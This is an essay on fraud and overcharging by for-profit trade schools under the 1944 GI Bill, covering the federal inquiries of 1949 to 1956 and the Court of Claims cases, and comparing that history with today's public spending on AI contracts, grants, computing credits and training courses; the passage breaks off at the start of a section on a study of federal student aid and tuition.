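# Fly-by-night schools under the GI Bill and the risk of similar abuse of public money for AI

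## The GI Bill's tuition payments and the public money now spent on AI

The GI Bill, formally the Servicemen's Readjustment Act of 1944, gave US veterans of the Second World War tuition, living allowances, cheap loans and unemployment pay. Its education programme trained nearly eight million people. It also drew thousands of new for-profit trade schools into business, and some of their owners wanted little more than the tuition money. Today the US government buys artificial intelligence (AI) products, funds AI research, provides computing power and helps people pay for AI courses. The schools of the 1940s are relevant to overseeing this spending because a government that pays for something it does not use, or cannot easily judge, may attract sellers who deliver very little.

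Congress has since passed other laws known as the GI Bill, including one in 1952 for Korean War veterans and one in 2008 for people who served after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 1944 law had the fewest safeguards.

### The 1944 Act

Fear of mass unemployment lay behind the GI Bill. During the war the Department of Labor expected 15 million men and women to leave the forces without jobs, according to the National Archives' *Servicemen's Readjustment Act (1944)*. The return of troops from the First World War had gone badly. In 1932 soldiers drove 20,000 jobless veterans of that war out of their camp near the Capitol and burned it, an episode that the Congressional Research Service's *GI Bills Enacted Prior to 2008 and Related Veterans' Educational Assistance Programs* (2017) treats as part of the background to the Act. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, designed the main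 features of the new bill, both chambers passed it unanimously, and President Franklin D. Roosevelt signed it on 22 June 1944. The programme was generous about who could join and where they could study, which made sense given that it had to absorb millions of people quickly.

The U.S. Congress's *Servicemen's Readjustment Act of 1944* (1944) opened the education benefit to anyone who had served at any time between 16 September 1940 and the end of the war and had left the forces on terms other than dishonourable. Veterans needed at least ninety days of service unless they had a disability from service. The original text also required that the war had interrupted their education or that they wanted a refresher or retraining course. Anyone who had entered the forces at 25 or younger automatically met this requirement, and Congress dropped it in December 1945. From then on, veterans could study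 for one year plus the length of their service, up to four years in all, so two years of service gave them three years of study.

Under the GI Bill, the federal Veterans Administration (VA) paid schools directly for the "customary cost of tuition" and the usual laboratory, library and health fees. It could also pay for books, supplies and equipment, up to a total of $500 for an ordinary school year. Veterans received a separate living allowance, at first $50 a month, or $75 with a dependant. By 1948 the monthly allowance for full-time study at a school had risen to $75, or $105 with one dependant and $120 with more than one. The VA paid no tuition to employers who trained veterans on the job.

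Two details of the tuition rule gave schools leeway in what they charged. A school with no established fee could still collect tuition, because the head of the VA could set a "fair and reasonable" payment within the $500 limit. The way VA offices worked out these rates later became one of the programme's main weaknesses. After the 1945 amendments, a veteran could also choose a course that cost more than $500 a year and use up the entitlement faster. The veteran paid no cash in either case.

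The veteran chose the course and the school, in any state, as long as the school would admit him and was on an approved list. Each state's own agency drew up that list, and the head of the VA could add schools to it. The law deliberately gave the federal government little power over what happened inside the schools. Paragraph 8 of the education provisions, reprinted with later amendments in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Servicemen's Readjustment Act of 1944* (1948), forbade federal agencies to exercise "any supervision or control, whatsoever" over a state education agency or a school. Because the VA paid for the classes veterans attended, the GI Bill was a very large example of third-party payment, in which the person who uses a service is not the one who pays for it.

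Sources differ on how many veterans took each kind of training. The final VA count, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, is 7.8 million people trained out of 15.4 million veterans. Some 2.23 million went to college and 3.48 million to other schools, while 1.4 million trained on the job and 690,000 on farms. The programme cost $14.5 billion, or $1,859 for each participant. The Century Foundation, a think tank that has published a history of scandals at for-profit colleges, uses a finer breakdown from a 1952 House committee report. It lists 2.2 million veterans at college, 2.4 million at trade, technical and business schools, and 637,000 on correspondence courses. That makes about three million below college level, compared with the VA's 3.48 million. The two numbers need not conflict, because the House committee was counting before the programme had ended and the VA's "other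 schools" probably included high schools and adult classes. The National Archives figure of 3.4 million for on-the-job training is unreliable, because its three categories add up to 9.2 million, well over the eight million veterans in its own total. The VA's categories add up exactly.

For-profit schools, then called proprietary schools, had only part of this trade, since cities and states ran vocational schools too. A presidential commission that reported in 1956 cited a January 1951 estimate that 1,677,000 veterans had attended for-profit schools, a little over half of the three million. The Century Foundation quotes this estimate but also writes that more veterans used their benefits at for-profit vocational schools than at public and nonprofit colleges. The estimate is too low to support that claim, which is true only if more than seven in ten of the three million attended for-profit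 schools.

The Congressional Research Service describes the Act as "generally considered successful" in averting unemployment and in raising the education and productivity of the workforce. American colleges awarded more than twice as many degrees in 1950 as in 1940. The VA estimated that extra income tax alone would repay the cost several times over, though it was assessing its own programme. But Black veterans often could not get the Act's home loans, because banks would not lend in Black neighbourhoods and discrimination kept these veterans out of white ones.

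The abuse was concentrated in for-profit schools below college level. Investigators spent much of the period from 1949 to 1956 documenting it, and the Congressional Research Service concludes from their work that direct payment led to overcharging, above all by for-profit vocational schools, and that some institutions existed solely to profit from the programme. The Act may still have been a bargain. Colleges took in more than two million veterans under the same payment rule, with the same $500 ceiling, and drew far fewer complaints. The abuse required both a generous payer and sellers who could open quickly on the strength of the payments and had no reputation to protect.

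### Four channels of public money for AI

Public money now reaches AI firms mainly through purchase contracts, research and business grants, computing credits, and subsidies for training courses. These channels differ in who picks the seller and who uses what the seller provides.

Under a purchase contract, a public agency pays a company for an AI product or service to use in its own work. Agency officials choose the seller, usually under federal procurement rules, and agency staff usually use what is bought, although the results often affect other people. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, bought a licence for face-matching software that helps check travellers' identities at airports. Sometimes a vendor adds AI that the agency did not request. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies by the Government Accountability Office,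 the audit arm of Congress, describes one such case. The General Services Administration, which does much of the government's shared buying, acquired a program for tracking building maintenance and found that the vendor had added a chatbot nobody had specified.

According to GAO, Congress appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI efforts across the government in a single 2025 law, and in July of that year the Defense Department signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. GAO's review does not give a total for AI contracts. The nearest thing to one is in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for the Brookings Institution. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched the descriptions of federal contracts for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 contracts dating from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion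 under these contracts. The contracts could be worth $91.8 billion if agencies used every option and ordered up to every limit, and the Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion of that.

A keyword search misses an AI system whose contract calls it "analytics", and it counts a large contract in full even when AI is a small part of the job. The larger number is also a ceiling, and the government has committed less than a tenth of it. The $7.2 billion is the better guide. It comes to about $2.9 billion a year over the thirty months, a small share of the roughly $793 billion in total federal contract commitments in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026).

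A grant pays a university, a laboratory or a company to do research or develop a product, and the agency does not expect to receive the product for its own use. Agency officials choose among proposals, often with advice from outside experts, and the recipient is frequently the first to use the result. The President's budget requested $2.8 billion for AI research and development in fiscal year 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Congress may or may not have met that request, which also covers research that agencies do themselves, so the amount that goes to companies as grants must be smaller. The White House has also pledged $5 billion for AI in science. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that this money would come out of the National Science Foundation,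 NASA and other agencies, as Scientific American reported, at a time when federal research funding as a whole was set to fall. Some of the growth in AI grants may therefore be money that used to go to other fields, and applicants from those fields have a reason to describe their work as AI.

A computing credit is a right to use a set amount of computing power that a public body has paid for or subsidised. Credits are valuable because training large AI models takes a great deal of computing. GAO cites Stanford University research that the computing power behind notable models doubles about every five months. The public body decides which researchers or young companies get credits, and the recipients decide what to run. The money goes to whoever owns the machines, so a credit can support two private parties at once, the user and the seller of the computing.

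Training subsidies are the most familiar of the four to anyone who knows the GI Bill. A public body pays the provider all or part of the fee for a course in AI skills. It usually sets the conditions that providers must meet, and a worker or an employer then picks the course. The public body has only indirect ways of finding out whether the student learned anything useful.

Neither the contract count nor the research budget shows separately what the government spends on computing credits or on AI courses. The National Science and Technology Council has budget categories for high-capability computing infrastructure and for education and workforce, but it defined both for computing and networking research in general. Their totals would not measure spending on either credits or courses, and an estimate based on them would be worse than no estimate.

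### Whether the same sellers come

The trade schools behind the GI Bill's scandals were fly-by-night providers, meaning sellers set up mainly to collect public money, with little concern for what they delivered and little to lose if they closed. Contracts, grants, credits and training subsidies for AI could attract the same kind of seller.

The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of the GI Bill's education programme at $114.7 billion in 2008 dollars, or close to $10 billion a year over its twelve years. That is more than three times what agencies have been committing each year to the AI contracts in the Brookings count, and the gap is wider after inflation, since a dollar buys less in 2026 than it did in 2008. But a smaller programme can still be abused if fly-by-night providers can get its payments.

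The number of sellers is more suggestive but harder to interpret. Denford and colleagues found that 87 percent of the firms in their data held only one or two contracts, while a few large firms held much of the value. They take the many small vendors as a sign of a healthy, still evolving market, and they may well be right. But the contract counts would look similar if people had rushed in because the government was paying, as they did into trade schools after 1944. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the sellers delivered, whether anyone checked, and what a seller stood to lose by delivering little.

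## What counts as a fly-by-night provider: the findings of 1949 to 1956

In August 1949 the Associated Press reporter Rowland Evans wrote that the VA wanted to curb veterans' enrolment in fly-by-night schools. He quoted H. V. Stirling, who ran the education programme, as warning that taxpayers would otherwise be "bled white", according to The Century Foundation. The term "fly-by-night" covered owners who committed a crime by billing the VA for students who had never enrolled, but also owners who broke no law and taught a trade properly in towns with no openings for it.

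It helps to separate five problems:

- Billing fraud: the school makes a false statement to get paid, for example by charging for students who do not exist.
- Misleading advertising: the school recruits students with claims about its training, or about jobs, that it cannot support.
- Poor teaching: students attend and learn little of use.
- Teaching for trades with no jobs: the instruction is competent, but graduates cannot find work in the trade.
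- Honest failure: the owner tries to teach well and does not manage it, perhaps because the method does not work or the money runs out.

A school could have several of these problems at once. An auditor can find a false bill in the school's records, but judging the teaching takes someone who knows the trade and visits the classroom. Whether a school was a fly-by-night provider depends on why the owner opened it and what he would lose by closing it, which is not quite the same as having any of the five problems. The investigators of 1949 to 1956 mostly recorded what schools did, so we usually have to infer the owner's motive.

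### The number of schools

Suspicion fell mainly on new schools. On 6 February 1950 the New York Times reported that 8,800 for-profit schools below college level had approval to train veterans, and that more than 5,600 of them had opened since 1944. *Blindly Discriminating* (Althoff and Szerman 2026), an economic study of the GI Bill and race, reproduces the article. By these figures, fewer than 3,200 of the schools were older than the Act, so the total was nearly three times the number of older schools. The Century Foundation, citing a 1952 House committee report, similarly says that for-profit schools tripled in five years.

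Althoff and Szerman give a far steeper rise, from 100 vocational institutions before the war to more than 10,000 by 1950, citing two histories of the GI Bill. Tripling is the safer estimate, because the 1950 list includes some 3,200 older schools. That is hard to reconcile with a starting point of 100, unless the 100 covers only a narrow class of school.

The other counts differ mostly because they measure different things. Carl Gray, the head of the VA, reported more than 7,500 for-profit schools on the approved lists in 1949. Estimates of 9,000 to 13,000, which The Century Foundation traces to congressional testimony from 1974, include every for-profit school that took part in the first five years, however briefly. If both counts are roughly right, between 1,500 and 5,500 schools had dropped out of the programme by 1949.

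This heavy turnover is what one would expect if many owners had little to lose by closing. But a school could also leave because its state withdrew its approval, or because a competent owner could not attract enough students. There seems to be no breakdown of the departures by cause. Being new was also not a fault in itself, since millions of veterans wanted training that the existing schools did not have room to give.

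### Who investigated, and how they chose their schools

The VA carried out the first large inquiry. In 1949 Senator Elbert Thomas, who chaired the Senate committee on labour and public welfare, asked Gray for a report on education under the GI Bill, and Gray delivered 200 pages in January 1950. The VA had identified 1,237 schools with irregular or questionable practices, and 963 of them, or 78 percent, were for-profit. In another count, 299 of the 329 schools that had lost their accreditation were for-profit. "Accreditation" here probably means a place on a state's approved list, since Congress brought private accrediting associations into the programme only in 1952.

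The 963 schools were about 13 percent of the for-profit schools then on the lists. The VA may have found nothing wrong at the others, or it may not have looked. "Irregular or questionable" could cover anything from invented students to careless paperwork. The 78 percent share does not by itself show that for-profit schools behaved worse than public ones, because that depends on how many schools of each kind there were. The figure for lost accreditation is somewhat stronger evidence, since somebody had to decide that each of those schools should lose its accreditation.

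President Harry Truman wrote to Congress about the trade schools on 13 February 1950. The Century Foundation presents his message as a response to Gray's report. The message itself (Truman Library, 1950) refers to a joint study that Truman had ordered from Gray and the director of the Bureau of the Budget. Truman praised the Act and criticized only the "belated growth" of certain kinds of trade and vocational training. He wrote that the instruction in some cases fell below reasonable standards, and that in "a good many instances" veterans had trained for work that did not suit them or that they would be unable to find. The message contains no figures and does not mention fraud.

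Truman also counted every trade course that did not contribute substantially to a veteran's return to working life as a failure of that part of the programme. This demanding standard is a reasonable test of whether the government got what it paid for, but a poor test of whether a school was dishonest, because a conscientious teacher in a declining trade would also fail it.

Congress then set up a House select committee under Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat and decorated veteran. It worked for thirteen months and held eighteen days of hearings between June and September 1951. The printed record, *Investigation of Veterans' Educational Program*, fills 1,151 pages. The committee also compiled case files on 258 for-profit schools. In February 1952 it reported about fifty court cases in which schools or their executives had been convicted of fraud and abuse, and about ninety similar cases pending.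 It concluded that exploitation by private schools was "widespread" and that hundreds of millions of dollars had been spent on worthless training.

These numbers don't show how common fraud was. The committee's job was to examine abuse, so its files were bound to lean towards schools that already looked suspect, and its findings about 258 such schools can't be applied to the thousands it did not examine. The court cases understate fraud, because prosecutors had to prove deliberate dishonesty and many weak or greedy schools would never have come to court. Even if every pending case had ended in a conviction, the total of about 140 would have been less than 2 percent of the 8,800 schools on the 1950 list. The true share of fraudulent schools was probably higher than 2 percent, but these sources don't show how much higher.

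Teague's committee also asked the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) to survey veterans' training in six states. The office's chief of investigations wrote the report, which examined how the VA ran the programme.

The last inquiry came after most of the schools' business had ended. In January 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower created a seven-member commission on veterans' pensions under General Omar Bradley. Its subject was much wider than trade schools, and it judged that the programmes were on the whole meeting veterans' needs effectively, according to the Social Security Bulletin's *President's Commission on Veterans' Pensions Recommendations*. But its report of April 1956 criticised for-profit schools for overcharging, teaching poorly and training people in fields with bad prospects. This criticism is less likely to have been partisan because a Democratic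 committee chairman and a commission appointed by a Republican president agreed on it, though the commission could also draw on the earlier findings.

### False bills and misleading advertising

Billing fraud is the best documented of the five problems. According to Veterans Education Success (2019), an advocacy group for student veterans, Teague's committee found that for-profit schools below college level had falsified attendance records and the cost data that the VA used to set their tuition. The schools had also overcharged for books and supplies and billed for students who were not enrolled. The Bradley Commission reaffirmed these findings.

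A lawsuit over a Chicago beauty school gives the details of one false claim. The E. Burnham School of Beauty Culture had taught only women before 1944. By May 1946 it had 111 male veterans, and it told the VA that it had too few customers for them to practise on. It asked to hire live models at 50 cents an hour. The VA agreed on condition that it would pay only what the school actually spent. The school then submitted four vouchers for model fees, totalling $11,066.50. Its president certified on each one that the expenses were actual costs and that the fees were no higher than other students paid.

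When the school sued for the money, the Court of Claims found that the school had never paid any models. The "models" were customers who had paid the school for cheap hairdressing, including $22,503 in 1948 alone. Judge Whitaker, writing for the court, called the certificates false and dismissed the suit. The court saw no need to declare the claim forfeit for fraud because the school had already lost. The government conceded that it was too late to collect a $2,000 penalty on each voucher.

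The Burnham school does not look like a fly-by-night provider in other respects. It had been in business for many years and taught large numbers of women who were not veterans, with the same instruction and tuition as the veterans. Its owners had customers and a reputation to lose. They still made false claims once they could bill the government for something difficult to check from a regional office. Checks aimed only at new or disreputable schools would have missed them.

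Overcharging was much more common than proven fraud. Althoff and Szerman cite a 1949 audit, described in the Teague report, in which auditors questioned payments to 65 percent of vocational schools and the government recovered $1.35 million. That was tiny compared with the $2.5 billion a year the VA was spending on veterans' education, according to the New York Times. Either the questioned sums were mostly small or the government had trouble getting its money back. Some questioned payments may also have come from honest disagreements over what the rules allowed.

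There is less evidence on advertising. The General Accounting Office concluded from its six-state survey that newer for-profit schools ran promotional campaigns specifically to attract veterans, and that these were "often misleading" and full of extravagant claims. The Century Foundation, which quotes the passage, gives no count of the schools involved, and the six states may not have been typical. Journalists described similar practices. In *Collier's* in 1948, H. A. Ramey complained that schools had induced veterans, often "by high-pressure methods", to spend their benefits on training as dancing instructors. Congress stopped paying for recreational courses that year.

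Extravagant advertising fits the definition of a fly-by-night provider better than false billing does. A school that expects to live on one wave of veterans has much less reason to avoid promises its graduates will find to be untrue than a school that expects to be around for decades. Still, good schools advertise too, and an over-optimistic advertisement may reflect an owner's real hopes.

### Poor teaching and missing jobs

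Teague's committee wrote that "irresponsible persons who are not educators" were running many of the schools and that veterans were receiving little or no instruction of value. Its report included a photograph of a school for car mechanics that the VA had approved to train fifty veterans per shift, in premises that Althoff and Szerman describe as clearly too small. The school later lost its approval. A room that cannot hold the class is good evidence of poor teaching because anyone can see the problem without knowing the owner's intentions or waiting to see what happens to the students.

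The Bradley Commission's best-known figure, that only 20 percent of veterans at for-profit schools completed their courses, is weaker evidence. It comes from the same January 1951 estimate as the count of those veterans, and would mean that about 335,000 finished and more than 1.3 million did not. But the education programme still had five years to run, and some of the veterans without a certificate may have been halfway through a course. Others may have left because they had learned enough to get a job, which is a success for a trade school. Some probably enrolled mainly for the living allowance. The estimate also means little without a completion rate for public trade schools, which taught similar students under the same law. It shows that the government paid for a great deal of unfinished training, but not how much of the waste was the schools' fault.

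The commission admitted that it had no reliable information on how many graduates of for-profit schools found work in the trades they had studied. The complaint about overcrowded trades therefore rested on what officials knew of the labour market. That was enough to show that thousands of veterans were training for fields with few openings, but not which schools placed their students in jobs.

Census records give a better idea of what the training was worth, and the picture is worst for Black veterans. Althoff and Szerman compared men born just early enough to be drafted in the Second World War with otherwise similar men born slightly too late, so a difference in their later education probably comes from military service and the benefits that followed. Among Black men, the older group was 3.3 percentage points more likely to have completed a vocational course by 1970. Birth date changed whether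 a man became a veteran in only about nine cases out of a hundred. For those men, the estimated effect is about 36 points, on top of a base rate of 27 percent, though anything from about 7 to 64 points is compatible with the data. White men showed no such rise in vocational training, but the rate of college completion roughly doubled for those whom the cutoff made veterans.

The courses do not seem to have helped Black veterans earn more. In the 1970 census, white men with vocational training had incomes 9 to 10 percent higher than white men of similar age and schooling without it. For Black men the difference was 1 or 2 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This comparison does not use the birth-date method, so it may partly reflect which men chose such courses. Althoff and Szerman blame both bad schools and discriminatory employers, but they cannot tell from their data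 how much each contributed. A school could have trained a Black veteran well as a mechanic in a town where no garage would hire him as one.

The census question covered only completed courses. Black veterans who finished their training gained little from it on average, so neither completing a course nor dropping out is good evidence of how well it was taught. The question also covered armed forces schools, so some of the measured increase could come from training during military service.

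Many of these men had few alternatives. Turner and Bound (2003), in *Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide*, found that the war and the GI Bill together substantially raised the education of white men and of Black men born outside the South. The Act did little to raise college attainment among Black veterans whose choices were limited to the South's segregated colleges. Althoff and Szerman tested whether a shortage of places at Black colleges was the reason. They found nearly the same effect where such colleges were close as where they were scarce, and concluded that VA counsellors steered Black veterans away from college. Local committees also allowed few schools to teach Black veterans the standard trades. Under those conditions, a weak school could keep its students without improving.

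Althoff and Szerman also link the vocational courses to fraud. In the seven states where Teague's committee had found at least three schools with indictments or convictions, the older group of Black men was 6.5 percentage points more likely to have vocational training. Elsewhere the difference was essentially zero. This comparison of states is suggestive, but it does not show that the men attended the fraudulent schools, and the number of indictments in a state depends partly on how hard its prosecutors worked.

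Some Black veterans did well, though a single case does not change the averages. Jacobin's *No, the GI Bill Did Not Make Racial Inequality Worse* (2023) describes Gentry Torian, who fought in the only all-Black infantry division in the Italian campaign and used the GI Bill to become a public schoolteacher. Torian later called the bill "the only good thing" about America after the war.

### Cases that test the definition

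Some schools are hard to classify even when the facts are clear. The Century Foundation describes veterans who enrolled in television-repair courses and left as soon as they had the free set that came with enrolment. Nobody had deceived them, and they lost only a little of their entitlement. The school may not have lied either. VA rules let schools charge for equipment that a course required if they certified its actual cost and its delivery to the student, and a television set is reasonable equipment for a television-repair course. A school could deliver the set, bill for it accurately and still be running a scheme to sell television sets to the government.

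A school could be a fly-by-night provider without committing billing fraud. The criterion is whether the owner cared if anyone stayed to learn. An outsider could look for signs of this in the school's advertisements, the number of students who left in the first weeks, and whether it had enough benches and teachers for its students.

How often this happened is unclear. The Century Foundation names no school and does not say how many veterans did it. Its supporting note reports that 546,000 veterans changed courses in 1949, against 26,000 in 1946. Some may have been collecting free equipment, while others may have been leaving a bad school or correcting a poor choice.

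Suppose a working tailor opens a tailoring school in 1946, in a city that already has more tailors than it needs. He teaches well and bills accurately, but most of his graduates end up in other work. The courses have failed by Truman's standard, but he is not a fly-by-night provider, because he cares about what he delivers. He would be one if he advertised tailoring jobs that he knew did not exist, or kept recruiting for years after seeing that his graduates could not find any. His stake in the business also matters, because a tailor with a shop and a local reputation has more to lose than someone who has rented a room and some sewing machines for as long as the payments last.

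The Robert Louis Stevenson School in New York, described in the U.S. Court of Claims case *Rubinstein v. United States*, is harder still to classify. Annette Rubinstein, an experienced teacher with a doctorate from Columbia University, owned the school from 1934 to 1952. The state had accredited it as a high school. In 1946 it offered 250 places to veterans, and over the next few years Rubinstein phased out the children's classes until nearly all the students were adults, most of them on the GI Bill. By the end the school depended on public money, though she had not founded it for that purpose.

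From about 1949 the school had many Puerto Rican veterans who struggled with English, and others with little schooling. It first put them in regular classes with extra help, but they could not keep up, the other students suffered and the teachers were overburdened. This was an honest failure, and the school responded by creating easier classes, some below high-school level. The court official who heard the case thought the change followed sound educational policy.

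The VA nevertheless refused to pay many of the school's bills from 1949 to 1952. Rubinstein sued for $314,769, and the government demanded $456,987 back for earlier overcharges. One of its examples was $36.78 for two English classes that one veteran took. The government argued that the school was approved only as a high school and could not charge for easier work. The official rejected that argument, partly because the VA itself had sent veterans there for courses such as "Beginner's English". In 1960 he recommended that each side recover part of what it claimed, and the court agreed.

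## Payment by a third party at a price based on the seller's costs

Schools billed the VA rather than the veteran, so schools and the VA had to agree on a price. At first the VA paid whatever a school said it charged other students. From 1948 it required many for-profit schools to justify their rates with cost figures, and in 1949 Congress let those schools keep a rate once they had held contracts for two consecutive years. Schools could overcharge the government under each of these arrangements, but in different ways.

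### How the VA set a school's rate

"Customary cost" meant the fee that students without federal benefits paid for the same course. From 1945 the VA took this fee from the school's catalogue, or accepted a signed statement if the school did not print one. By 1947 schools reported their fees on standard forms. In *National School of Aeronautics, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Madden described how a school could raise its fee at any time by sending in a new form, and the VA then had to pay it, up to the $500 limit. The amended Act allowed a school to apply for more if its usual fee did not cover its teaching, but had no matching provision for a usual fee that was too high.

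Madden wrote that Congress had apparently assumed most veterans would go to established schools with many students who paid their own fees. If those students were willing to pay the fee, the government was unlikely to be paying too much. But at a school full of veterans, hardly anyone else paid the published fee, so the owner could set it at almost any amount. The court found that many schools had raised their fees to just under $500 regardless of what the training was worth, and that new schools had charged that much from the start.

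In September 1947 the VA allowed its regional managers to negotiate prices with schools that charged too much. From July 1948 it required negotiated contracts with for-profit schools that had opened since the GI Bill became law and had mostly veterans as students. These schools had to submit cost data, a certified statement of their expenses and of the hours they had taught. Judge Littleton, in *Roberts v. United States*, set out how the VA turned this into a price:

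1. The school listed its spending on teachers, supplies, rent, heating, taxes, administration and a limited amount of advertising. It could not include sales commissions, or a base salary of more than $10,000 a year for an owner.
2. A contract officer at the regional VA office recommended cuts to items that looked unreasonable, and a higher office decided.
3. The VA added a profit of up to 10 percent of the fee that other students paid.
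4. It divided the total by the number of student hours taught, and wrote the resulting hourly rate into a contract.

In March 1949 the VA extended the requirement to schools that had closed and reopened since 1944 and to nonprofit schools other than colleges. Many schools refused to sign, hoping that the courts would strike the rule down, but they had little success. In *Metropolitan Training Center v. Gray*, a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the cost-data rule from a school where 95 percent of the students were veterans. The court reasoned that Congress could not protect the Treasury from overcharging without such safeguards.

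At the VA's request, Congress also wrote the rule into law on 24 August 1949. Under the new law a course had no customary cost if most of its students were veterans and the school was new, had closed for a time, had raised its charges by more than 25 percent, or had not taught the course to other students before June 1944. The VA had to work out a "fair and reasonable" rate instead. Nonprofit colleges were exempt. Schools complained that filing cost data every year would be a burden, so Congress agreed that once a school had held contracts for two successive years, the rate in the latest one would become its customary cost. Congress chose two years because many schools had only estimates to submit in the first. The U.S. Congress (1950) kept this freeze on rates when it rewrote the law the following July.

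The National School of Aeronautics, which despite its name taught shoe repair, plumbing and other trades in Kansas City, signed its first cost-based contract in March 1949 and a second a year later at much lower rates. It sued, arguing that Congress had frozen the earlier rates. The difference between the two sets of rates came to $232,441.80 for one year of teaching. The school, which had closed in February 1952, lost the case and owed the government $70,533.94.

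The VA estimated that its own policy of negotiating contracts saved about $35 million a year. That was equal to only 1.4 percent of its yearly spending on veterans' education, but that spending included colleges, whose prices the contracts did not affect.

### Two lawsuits over cost data

In 1958 the Court of Claims decided two disputes that show what could go wrong when a price is based on the seller's figures. The government won one and lost the other.

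The Roberts school in New York taught car body repair and furniture upholstery. In the summer of 1948 it gave the VA a statement that included all its expenses for the previous eleven months but left out many of the hours it had taught. Its accountant had counted only the hours on bills that the VA had paid. The VA set the rate by dividing costs by hours, so the missing hours raised it.

| Course | Student hours reported | Student hours taught | Hourly rate on the reported hours | Hourly rate on the true hours |
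|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car body repair | 199,261 | 277,664 | 64.8 cents | 46.7 cents |
| Furniture upholstery | 61,445 | 119,228 | 76.9 cents | 54.2 cents |

The VA had a clue that something was wrong, because the reported hours made the upholstery course seem to have too many teachers for its students. Officials responded by cutting the teaching costs they would allow. A field agent also spot-checked the statement at the school, including the attendance figures, but missed the error. Then the rates froze, so the faulty statement set the school's price for three years. The General Accounting Office found the error in 1951, after choosing the school for audit as a typical one, without suspecting wrongdoing. The VA stopped paying in August of that year.

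The owners sued for their unpaid bills. They argued that the mistake was the VA's because it had checked the figures and set the rates. Littleton replied that accepting this would "place a premium on attempts to pad cost figures", since a school could plead a misunderstanding if caught early and keep the money if caught late. The court found that the government had overpaid by $681,815.80. The VA had already held back $609,921.17, so the school owed $71,894.63.

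The court did not call this fraud. The accountant blamed a heading on the VA's form, "Paid Student Hours of Attendance", and said he had never had the instructions that ruled out his method. But a VA official testified that the two of them had used those instructions in their discussions. In more than a hundred audits of New York trade schools, the General Accounting Office found no other school that had counted its hours this way. The error was easy to make, though, and a school could have got almost any rate it wanted by holding back its bills for a few months.

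W. A. Sawyer ran a radio broadcasting school in Portland, Oregon. He also presented a daily music programme on a local station and ran an advertising business, partly from the school's office. The VA stopped paying him in May 1952 after a few students complained. He kept teaching the veterans already enrolled until March 1953, then sued for $18,969.11. The government agreed that it owed him this under the contract, but demanded nearly $97,000 back for earlier overcharges.

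The government's main argument was that some of the school's rent, heating and other costs belonged to the advertising business. The VA's auditor had split these costs according to how much money each business took in, which assigned between 31 and 54 percent of them to advertising. Judge Whitaker, writing for the court, called this "manifestly absurd", because the advertising business used one office and the school had six classrooms and a workroom. The government also objected that Sawyer had counted part of his own salary as a cost of a technical course he did not teach, but the VA's contract officer had agreed to that arrangement. Its last objection was that the school had mixed students from different courses in one class. Oregon's education officials had investigated this and reported that the students got full instruction. An FBI investigation found no fraud, and the government conceded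 that there had been none. Sawyer won the whole sum, and the court dismissed the counterclaims.

The facts of the two cases explain their different results. The number of hours a school has taught is a matter of record, but the share of its rent that belongs to a side business is a judgement, and the government judged it poorly in Sawyer's case. The legal reasoning is harder to reconcile. Littleton cut the Roberts school's rate without finding that anyone meant to deceive, while Whitaker began from the position that Sawyer's contract stood unless he had fraudulently misrepresented the facts. The checking was slow in both cases. The government overpaid the Roberts school for three years, and Sawyer waited about six years for money he had earned.

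Cost data gave the VA a basis for bargaining. In 1949 Sawyer claimed costs and profit of $1.24 an hour for his broadcasting course. The VA allowed 82 cents in costs and about 15 cents in profit, and signed a contract at 97 cents. The school charged other students $1.46. If enough people paid that rate, the government was getting a good price.

### The arithmetic of a school's profit

The owner's incentives follow from a simple formula:

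profit = students × (price − cost per student)

A school that raises its price or cuts its teaching loses students if they pay for themselves, but a higher price drives nobody away if the government pays. The invented figures below describe a school that could attract 100 students at a fee of $300 while spending $200 on each.

| Who pays | What the owner does | Price | Cost per student | Students | Profit |
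|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The students | Nothing | $300 | $200 | 100 | $10,000 |
| The students | Raises the price | $500 | $200 | 10 | $3,000 |
| The students | Cuts teaching | $300 | $100 | 40 | $8,000 |
| The government | Nothing | $300 | $200 | 100 | $10,000 |
| The government | Raises the price | $500 | $200 | 100 | $30,000 |
| The government | Raises the price and cuts teaching | $500 | $100 | 90 | $36,000 |

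When students pay, the owner does best by leaving his price and his spending on teaching unchanged, but when the government pays, he does best by charging $500 and halving the spending on teaching. He stops at $500 because a higher price used up a veteran's entitlement faster, which gave the veteran a reason to care about the price. I have assumed that ten veterans leave when the teaching gets worse, since a bad course still cost them time and entitlement. If many more had left, cutting the teaching would not have been profitable. Congress tried to give veterans a reason to care about price as well when it stopped paying schools directly for Korean War veterans and instead gave each veteran a flat $110 a month for tuition and living costs. The American Legion dates this change to the 1952 law.

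Once the VA set the price at reported cost plus an allowance for profit, a school could no longer gain by publishing a high fee, but it could gain by overstating its costs or understating its hours. For example, if a school spends $200 on each student and the VA allows $30 for profit, the owner earns $30 a student by reporting the true cost and $90 by reporting a cost of $260.

The 10 percent limit on profit was also weaker than it looks, because the VA calculated the percentage from the fee that other students paid. At the Roberts school, veterans accounted for 98 percent of the reported hours in car body repair, so raising the fee for the remaining 2 percent would have cost the school very little.

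The freeze again rewarded schools for cutting teaching. Before then, when schools still had to file cost data, a school that spent less one year got a lower rate the next. Once its rate was fixed at, say, $230 a student, a school that cut its spending from $200 to $150 a student could make $80 a student every year instead of $30. Fixed prices also give owners a reason to look for cheaper ways to teach the same thing, because they keep the savings. But the buyer then has to be able to tell whether a school has found a cheaper way to teach or is teaching worse.

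### For-profit schools with and without federal aid

*Does Federal Student Aid Raise Tuition?* (Cellini and Goldin, 2014) comes close to testing the first part of this, the effect of a subsidy on price. Since 1965 the federal government has helped students pay for college and trade school with grants and loans known as Title IV aid. Some for-profit schools qualify to take students with this aid, while others teach the same trades without it. The study compared the prices of the two groups in Florida, Michigan and Wisconsin, using state records from 2005 to 2010.

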